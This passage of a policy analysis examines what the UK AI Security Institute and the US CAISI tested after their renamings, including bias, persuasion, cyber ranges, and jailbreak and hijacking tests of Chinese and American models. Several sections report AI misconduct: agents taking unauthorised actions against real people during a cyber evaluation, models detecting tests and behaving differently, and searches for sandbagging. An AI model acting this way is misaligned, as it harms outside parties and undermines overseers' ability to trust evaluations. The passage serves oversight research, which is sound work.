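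Some oversight grew outside government offices. Seth and Sankarapu themselves report that independent testing of frontier models expanded, and they count 17 new or stronger governance instruments in at least 13 jurisdictions between 2019 and early 2026. Listing only the retreats therefore gives a one-sided picture.

Other commentators did not see the British change as a retreat. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) says the new name reflects a "broader mandate" that covers both safety and security. It gives the wrong month for the change. Ayesha Bhatti complained in the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the government was "doubling down" on narrow risks. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" instead, to promote good practice in using AI.

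Names are thus weak evidence, even when the words differ in meaning. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) uses the British renaming to show that "safety" and "security" have different roles in English-language policy, while the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. The distinction is real, but Kyle had blurred it. When Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation heard about the new name, he suggested a better test: "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*).

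### Four claims to check

Most of the criticisms can be restated as predictions about that work.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Work on societal harms stops | No new studies of bias, manipulation, privacy or psychological effects | New studies of these subjects, with staff or grants to support them |
| Work on loss of control shrinks | Fewer tests of whether models deceive people, copy themselves or resist oversight, or fewer staff on such work | As many tests as before, or more, and new research on keeping control |
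| Findings become less public | Fewer published results, or reports without the model's name, the method or the scores | Regular reports with enough detail for outsiders to check |
| Nobody else takes up the dropped work | No other body with the money and access to test frontier models for the dropped harms | A regulator, foreign institute or research group that publishes such tests |

A paper on societal harms from the spring of 2025 may describe research that began under the old remit, so the relevant date is when the work started. Research on persuasion may also reappear under the heading of misuse. Research on bias and discrimination needs a separate check, because work on other societal harms could continue without it.

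Whether loss of control was sidelined may depend on whether one counts the amount of work on it or its share of the total. If an institute doubles its tests for weapons and adds a few for deception, work on control has grown but makes up a smaller share. Kyle made Parliament a promise on this subject but did not report a result. Even a reassuring result would not prove that the danger is small, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Bengio's complaint was about world leaders, so an institute's work would not fully answer it if ministers ignored the findings.

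Secrecy is difficult to measure because outsiders can't count unpublished results. A practical alternative is to compare, model by model, what each institute published before and after the change. Khlaaf and Myers West give a reason to expect less openness, since companies protect commercial secrets and defence ministries classify how they use the technology. Rost nevertheless rates the British institute's accountability as "adequate", citing its published evaluations and open-source testing software. His rating is one analyst's judgement of the institute in 2026, so it doesn't show whether openness rose or fell. He also notes that if a company refuses to provide a model before release, no one is required to tell Parliament or the public.

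Others may have taken up the dropped work. The programmes and regulators that Kyle's department named are the first places to check for bias tests of frontier models. Foreign institutes may also run such tests. Rachovitsa quotes the director of South Korea's institute, who responded to the British and American changes by saying that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". A single foreign test would disprove the claim that nobody does this work, but it would not replace a programme. It would be fairer to compare everything the British institute planned to examine in 2023 with everything that other bodies with similar access to the models examine now.

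## What the UK institute assessed after the change of name

The institute had done little work on bias before Kyle excluded it in February 2025. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the fullest example, a test the institute used at the Bletchley summit to show delegates that a language model can give unfair career advice. Researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and had the model act as each teenager's friend and recommend a career. They varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. The model recommended that a teenager who liked French and history become a diplomat 93 per cent of the time when the parents were affluent, and 13 per cent of the time when they were less affluent. It usually suggested that the teenager with less affluent parents become a historian instead.

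The researchers chose careers because different advice can lead to different earnings. They also repeated an academic study of image generators, using newer models, and found that the pictures had improved but the stereotypes remained. The institute called this a demonstration for policymakers rather than robust research. In the same document, it planned to focus its next societal studies on psychological and "epistemic" effects, meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. That was a year before the renaming, so researchers had begun to move away from bias before Kyle told them to.

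### Which priorities the institute tested in 2024

By early 2024 the institute had slightly rearranged its four priorities. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) listed them as misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Under misuse, testers would concentrate on cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. Hogarth also announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead the work on societal impacts.

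The first published test results followed in May, when the institute had just over 30 technical researchers. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, the results covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. Societal impacts were the only priority missing. In October, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* still listed societal impacts as a priority, but its examples were the manipulation of people's beliefs and unsafe advice from chatbots, and did not include bias.

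Kyle's department later claimed that bias had "never been" a priority. The claim is wrong about the 2023 plans but nearly true of the 2024 tests.

In the May 2024 report, Hogarth also announced a programme to increase "societal resilience" to AI risks, so the phrase predates both Clifford's plan and the institute's new name.

### The research agenda of 2025

After the renaming, AISI published a new list of six risk areas in *Our Research Agenda*: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute chose risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that advanced AI particularly worsens, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. It continued its work on safeguards under a separate heading for solutions.

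Two of the six areas deal with societal harms. Human influence covers persuasion, deception and emotional bonds with chatbots. Societal resilience, which the institute called a new activity for 2025, covers overreliance on AI, instability in markets where many AI agents interact, labour market changes and the mass spread of AI-generated content. The institute therefore planned to study jobs, one of the main French concerns, although that task was not in Kyle's four documents.

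AISI published its results in December 2025 in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The chapter on societal impacts covers political persuasion, emotional dependence and critical infrastructure. The institute said it looks for impacts closely tied to what models can do, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". In 2023, officials had wanted to develop ways to measure diffuse effects as well.

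The institute's 2023 founding paper listed six items under societal impacts. The table compares its main reports from 2024 with its agenda and published studies since the change of name.

| Item in 2023 | Work described in 2024 | Work since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological impacts | Named as a focus for future studies | Surveys and trials on emotional dependence |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Named as a focus for future studies | Several large experiments |
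| Democracy and trust in institutions | No societal test described | A survey of voters and trials of chatbots as a source of political information |
| Privacy harms | No test described | A study meant to measure, among other things, how well chatbots trick people into revealing personal information |
| Biased outputs and reasoning | The career-advice and image demonstrations | Not on the agenda and not in the Trends Report |
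| Systemic discrimination | Touched on by the career-advice demonstration | Not on the agenda and not in the Trends Report |

The institute is still interested in career advice from AI, but it now wants to know whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers improves or harms people's wellbeing. Such a study could find that users are happier on average without detecting that the model recommends worse-paid jobs to poorer teenagers.

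The institute's own criteria for societal resilience make it hard to explain why it left out bias. The institute prioritises the sectors that matter most in people's lives, especially where people encounter AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". This would include tenants and benefits claimants whose applications a model has scored.

### Cyber-attacks, biology and crime

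Misuse remained the largest subject, and the tests became much harder. For the Bletchley summit, cybersecurity experts had split an attack into separate tasks and judged how well a language model did each one. The institute now uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an AI agent must carry out a long attack by itself. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would usually take a skilled human about 20 hours, according to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express in May 2026.

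The same month, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed a range called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Five months earlier, AISI had reported on the first three of nine stages in one of its ranges, and models seldom completed more than the easiest.

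Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, and a simulated network may be easier to attack than a company whose staff are watching for intruders. But other measurements show the same trend. In the Trends Report, the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that the doubling had sped up.

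In biology, the institute supplemented the question sets that Kyle had cited in Munich with studies of people using the models. It asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In other internal studies, novices with access to a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, though the Trends Report does not give the figures. These results are better evidence of danger than scores on question sets, but a feasible plan is still several steps from a weapon.

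The safeguards meant to stop such misuse have improved unevenly. The institute's experts tested two leading systems released six months apart, and needed 10 minutes to get round the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get round the second's. Both systems had safeguards against requests for help with biological misuse, the area companies guard most heavily. The experts eventually got past every system's safeguards, and they found little connection between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack.

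The institute has published less on criminal misuse, the main subject that Kyle added. The agenda describes a test in which the institute asked a range of models for help with crimes such as embezzlement. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or substantial help. The institute admitted that this tests only whether a model complies with a single written request, and it published no scores with the description. The Trends Report has no chapter on crime. Outsiders cannot tell how much work the new team has done, though officials may have good reasons to keep such results from criminals.

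There is clearer evidence that AISI followed Kyle's instruction to test models from any country. It compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and named two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. Kyle had said in Munich that the government could not discuss such results publicly, so in this case the institute was more open than he had said it could be.

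The institute's record on openness is mixed. Its Trends Report does not name the models it compares, so readers cannot use it to check a particular company's claims. But the institute has published cyber evaluations of named models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and before the renaming it published results from testing OpenAI's o1 jointly with the American institute. The Indian Express noted that it also keeps a lot of research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. This secrecy did not begin with the renaming, since the institute already planned in February 2024 to publish only a selection of its results.

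### Persuasion as a security risk

Research on persuasion is the clearest continuation of the old societal programme. In December 2025, *Science* published a study by the institute and several universities. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, the researchers tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

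*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Five of its eight authors work at the institute, some of them also at Oxford. One of the five is Summerfield, who took charge of the societal work in 2024. The researchers used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which did not exist in February 2025, so at least this part of the research took place under the new remit.

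In the first experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change in a control group, who chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000.

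| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The system still led them by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words and delayed each reply by roughly a minute and a half, the time the debaters had needed, its lead disappeared.

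This result indicates that the AI system won because it could supply far more information, not because it had discovered a special way of influencing people. Its replies averaged 294 words, against the debaters' 54. The advantage may therefore be smaller in speech, which delivers information more slowly than text. Participants also gave their second rating straight after the conversation, and opinions that change in a quarter of an hour may change back.

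In a further experiment, the researchers measured behaviour instead of opinions. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. Several of the same researchers had reached a related conclusion two months earlier in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026).

The institute kept studying persuasion although none of Kyle's four documents mentioned it, perhaps because it could easily present the work as a matter of security. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn of scams, disinformation, covert influence campaigns and AI systems that talk their human auditors into a wrong judgement. The Trends Report named persuasion as one of three domains "critical to security and innovation", alongside cyber and chemistry and biology, but put most of the persuasion results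 in the chapter on societal impacts.

Even with "security" in its name, the institute also published research on non-hostile uses of AI. It surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32 per cent of those who used chatbots had used them to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In experiments, looking up political issues with a chatbot had almost exactly the same effect on true and false beliefs as searching the internet. This work may have begun under the old name, but the institute published it ten months after Kyle said that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech. The study shows that researchers can examine political misinformation without judging opinions, by limiting themselves to factual claims.

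### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence is harder to describe as a security risk, since it doesn't require an attacker. The agenda connects it to security through manipulation, because people who form a one-sided bond with a chatbot may become easier to influence. The institute also pointed to recent cases in which chatbots had harmed users.

Its researchers surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the British census. In the past year, 33 per cent had used AI for emotional support or social contact, with 8 per cent doing so every week and 4 per cent every day. The summary of the Trends Report says "over a third", which is slightly too high. The survey measured use rather than dependence, and the 33 per cent includes anyone who used AI this way even once in the year.

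To look for signs of dependence, the researchers studied a Reddit forum with about 2.5 million members, where people discuss the companion service Character.AI. During one outage, users posted more than 30 times as often as in a normal hour. Complaints are common when any popular service fails, but many of these users described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some reported losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities. People who post during an outage are probably among the most attached, so the forum cannot show how common dependence is.

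Longer experiments are more informative. Gausen (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes studies in her talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* in which people came to want AI companionship more while enjoying it less, a pattern she compares to addiction. People became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking systems, so a developer who tested only extreme versions of a chatbot would miss the strongest effect.

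The work on dependence shows that the institute interpreted Kyle's new remit more flexibly than its wording suggested. A lonely user can become dependent on AI, and a biased system can reject a tenant, without a criminal or hostile state being involved. The institute studies dependence but has left bias off its agenda. Critics who predicted an end to all work on societal harms were therefore wrong, but Birtwistle's narrower complaint about bias was right.

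### More work on loss of control

The institute's work on loss of control grew after the renaming. The 2025 agenda describes 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, for example by obtaining computing power and money. On 11 tasks of this kind, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time by the summer of 2025. The tasks are simplified, and models did worst at the later stages, where they would have to install themselves on new machines and stay there.

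The researchers also looked for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide its abilities. They searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model that had reasoned openly about doing this without being told to. In a few cases, models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. At the end of 2025, the institute therefore saw that models were becoming more able to escape control, but it saw no evidence that they attempted it unprompted.

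In July 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* described a cyber evaluation in which the institute tested seven models in 122 runs with internet access. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm outside the test. It said this was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

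Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so there were fewer than 19 independent events. Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs overall, but Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43. The conditions were unusual because the institute had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. The institute's investigators could not yet tell whether, or when, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

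Even so, the incident is stronger evidence about control than most tests designed for the purpose, because nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. It happened during an evaluation of misuse, which is a reason not to judge a government's interest in loss of control only by the headings in its documents. It also reflects badly on the institute, whose staff had routinely allowed open internet access and had no live monitoring of what the agents did with it. They noticed the problem through general security checks, stopped the runs within about an hour and published an account that includes their own mistakes. They have since promised tighter limits on access and a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

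AISI's spending and research areas also indicate that its work on loss of control did not shrink after it dropped "safety" from its name. In February 2026 it announced grants for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, from a fund that had reached £27 million with the help of outside partners. It currently lists alignment, control and autonomy as separate research areas.

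### More money and a place at the centre of government

The government has also kept funding the institute as a whole. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees and was backed by £360 million of public money, according to The Indian Express. On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that ministers presented the money as protection against "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Their list did not include societal harms, although the institute may still spend some of the money on them.

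The Straits Times reports a separate £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, where AI will help scientists spot biological threats and track their spread. That work is different from checking whether a model helps someone create such a threat, so adding the two sums together overstates how much new money is going into assessing AI.

In July 2026, the Prime Minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates policy. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services moved there too. AISI now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office.

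Officials gave AI adoption, not security, as the reason for the move. They wrote that the Cabinet Office would lead the adoption of AI across the Civil Service, and that these responsibilities were moving to "deliver this step change". A worrying test result should now reach the Prime Minister's advisers more quickly, but the move also makes the conflict of interest that arose with the Anthropic agreement more serious. The same department now has to promote AI throughout government and oversee the scientists who may find that a model is unsafe to use.

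The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, questioned the wider reorganisation, arguing that the abolished department had made sense because it brought related policies together.

### The dispute over access to American models

The institute depends on voluntary agreements for most of its pre-release testing. This worked well in April 2026, when it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to the original Mythos Preview. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

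By September the arrangement looked much less secure. The Indian Express cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. In a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

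On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not give a full list, so it is unclear from his announcement whether Mythos 5.1 was included. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported that the tests followed work with the developers and the American government. Narayan said he was "very confident" about access to the newest models, but he admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

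If ministers removed "safety" and bias in 2025 partly to please Washington, the dispute shows that the concession did not guarantee access a year and a half later. It may have helped in the meantime, as the early access to Mythos suggests, but Anthropic could have granted that for its own reasons. Without early access, the institute can test any model only after its public release, and it may never see one that a company decides not to release.

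### Who handles bias now

In February 2025 Kyle promised that his own department, DSIT, would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. DSIT no longer exists. According to its remaining web page, its responsibilities went to the business and science department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office. The July 2026 fact sheet mentions neither programme, so it does not show which minister is now responsible for keeping that promise.

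According to the fact sheet, responsibility for misinformation and disinformation went to the culture department, along with online safety. The Office for Equality and Opportunity moved from the Cabinet Office to the housing and local government department, in the same reorganisation that brought the government's AI testers into the Cabinet Office. The equality officials and the testers could still work together, but nobody has an obvious duty to make them do so.

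Kyle's two programmes would have been only a partial substitute even if the department had survived, because he had not committed them to testing frontier models. The institute's career-advice test showed whether a model treated people differently by class or sex, and its researchers could have repeated it on every model they examined later.

A regulator or a university could take over this work without the institute's privileged access, because the test needs only invented profiles and a chatbot that answers questions. But it would have to wait until the model was on sale. By then employers and public services may already be using the model, and the developer has less reason to delay a product to correct a fault.

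## What the US centre assessed after the change of name

The US centre tested many more models than the public has heard about. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published at least five evaluations, all of Chinese models. It also tested American models by agreement with their developers, but it appears to have published no report devoted to any of them in this period. Under its old name it had published joint results with Britain on an American model, OpenAI's o1, and NIST still lists joint pre-release testing from that time.

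### Five evaluations of Chinese models

| Published | Chinese models | Main American models for comparison | What the centre measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Performance, cost, hijacking, safeguards, Chinese state narratives, adoption |
| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Performance, censorship in four languages, adoption |
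| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Performance, cost |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Performance, hijacking, safeguards against cyber and biological misuse |
| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | The American models most capable of cyber-attacks | Cyber-attacks, safeguards |

The centre's broadest evaluation was of DeepSeek's models in 2025. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks.

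DeepSeek did much worse on security. Testers tried to hijack AI agents with malicious instructions designed to divert them from a user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. The testers also tried a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. With it, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

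By May 2026 the centre was estimating how many months Chinese developers were behind. CAISI (2026) used a method based on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. The centre chose the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

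DeepSeek V4 Pro's rescaled score was 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose, the model had matched American models that were only two months old.

### A risk assessment or a comparison of rivals?

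Some of these results are more useful to a customer choosing a chatbot than to a security official. Three of the six main findings about DeepSeek in 2025 concern its performance, price and popularity. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro tested the model's cyber abilities but not its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking. Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates", and the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted the label "adversary AI" for the Chinese models. Comparing American and foreign systems was one of the six tasks Lutnick had given the centre.

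The comparison also helps officials assess risk. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so its developer cannot supervise how people use it. If Chinese open models are about eight months behind the American frontier, officials can estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability in a restricted American model becomes freely available. The estimate is rough because the eight-month figure averages five domains, and a model may catch up faster in one of them.

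The centre also published results unfavourable to American companies. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that American model as GPT-5 mini. The centre had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which the Chinese model did well.

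The two reports of July 2026 dealt more with risk. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57 per cent, both with some of their safeguards switched off. The Mythos Preview score is among the few public American government measurements of that model, and it appears only for comparison with a Chinese model.

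GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests in the centre's cyber test, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to develop an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The biology test recorded whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answer was correct, so it cannot show how much a would-be attacker would learn. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, although American closed models withstood the centre's own custom attacks for longer.

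When it compared safeguards, the centre tested the American models as the public gets them, including any extra filters that the developers run around them, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its paid service. It acknowledged that tests of that service might give different results. This is a fair test for an open model, because an attacker can run it in the same way and can also remove its built-in refusals. The results are a less reliable guide for a business that plans to buy Z.ai's service.

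The British and American bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot AI released the model. They tested it on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company's network from the British tests. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network has no defenders, so the testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems. Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights by 27 July, so companies had up to four days' warning before anyone could download them.

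The Kimi K3 report came out unusually quickly. In August 2026 a former State Department official wrote in Just Security that he had seen the American testers finish work on DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then "languish[ed] internally for months" because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. He considered the testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic" and thought the Kimi K3 report showed what clear direction could achieve. If his account is right, the leaders' indecision has contributed at least as much to the shortage of public results as the difficulty of the tests has.

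### Political content as a security matter

The Action Plan told the centre to examine Chinese models for censorship and Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. Lingua Sinica noted that this instruction appeared under a heading about free speech and American values. Two months later, NIST listed censorship, along with weak security, as a possible risk to "U.S. national security".

For the 2025 evaluation, the centre asked models politically sensitive questions and counted how often their answers repeated CCP narratives that the centre considered inaccurate or misleading. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American models. The centre therefore had to decide which political statements were false, the kind of decision Vance had objected to in Europe.

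CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking an "alignment score", the average percentage of CCP talking points that the model agreed with. It scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. The results are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had since added questions. On this evidence, the model would seldom repeat the party line to an American asking in English, but would do so more often to Chinese speakers abroad.

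These tests show how a government can stop studying a subject as misinformation and later take it up again as foreign influence. The two differ, because a foreign government that shapes what a popular chatbot tells millions of people may gain influence over them. But the method would work equally well for false claims about American elections or vaccines, and neither evaluation of Chinese state narratives mentions a test for these. The permitted test differs from the discouraged one in the origin of the false claim, not in how hard the claim is to measure or how much harm it might do.

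It is also unclear how much a test of the original model reveals about products built on it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, made from the first, answered that the evidence showed Uyghurs held in "internment-type facilities". By contrast, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's guidance. The result probably depends on the model and on how developers retrain it. An official worried about influence would therefore need to test the finished products too.

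None of the three evaluations published in 2026 includes a test for state narratives. The centre gave no reason for leaving it out. It may have lost interest in the subject or had more urgent work as the models became better at hacking.

### The evaluations outsiders cannot read

In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. The announcement does not name the earlier partners, but OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the safety institute in August 2024. NIST did not publish the old and new terms side by side, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies gave up or gained anything.

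Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what a model can do if an attacker gets past them. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities. By May the centre had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of models that the companies had still not released.

This count covers evaluations under agreements with developers, so it probably leaves out those of the Chinese models, which the centre can download without permission. It may include the joint work of 2024. The public can therefore read very few of the 40 or more evaluations, and perhaps none from after the change of name. NIST did not break the count down by subject, so it shows that the centre was active but not which risks it was studying.

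There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. An unreleased model is a commercial secret, and a detailed account of how it attacks a network could help a criminal. But the British institute has shown that a testing body can publish scores for named American models without giving away the method of attack.

Other agencies supply much of the expertise. Under President Biden, the safety institute had set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which brought in the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, from November 2024, lists the taskforce's subjects as including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The centre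 kept the taskforce after the renaming, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

The taskforce is the clearest evidence of continuity in the American case, because it shows that the institute was already organising its tests around national security seven months before Lutnick removed "safety" from its name. He cut back what the White House had promised in 2023 more than he cut the testing already under way, and Kyle did much the same in Britain.

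### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Trump administration had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models. A footnote in a letter released by the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) identifies the article as Amrith Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. They were worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The centre would continue to test models and share results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed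 nor denied the report, but told the newspaper that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that its findings on DeepSeek had helped businesses to avoid unsafe software. This makes security a reason to publish findings rather than withhold them, because a company cannot protect itself from a weakness that only the government knows about.

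The evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, after the reported order. The GLM-5.2 report has 8 July on its cover but quotes a share value from 17 July, so the centre was still working on it more than five weeks after the executive order. The pause may have been short, or it may have covered only American models. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, again described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. This seems correct for test results, because the Kimi K3 report appears to be the last. If "research" includes guidance, the description is too broad, since the centre had helped to publish practices for dealing with AI incidents a month earlier.

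In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, which it had developed with the centre. It is a set of 600 questions about chemical processes that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered 67 per cent. The models usually answered even the questions that they identified as having a possible harmful use. Refusals were no more common where the danger was high and the benefit low, contrary to what researchers had expected.

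### Leadership and money

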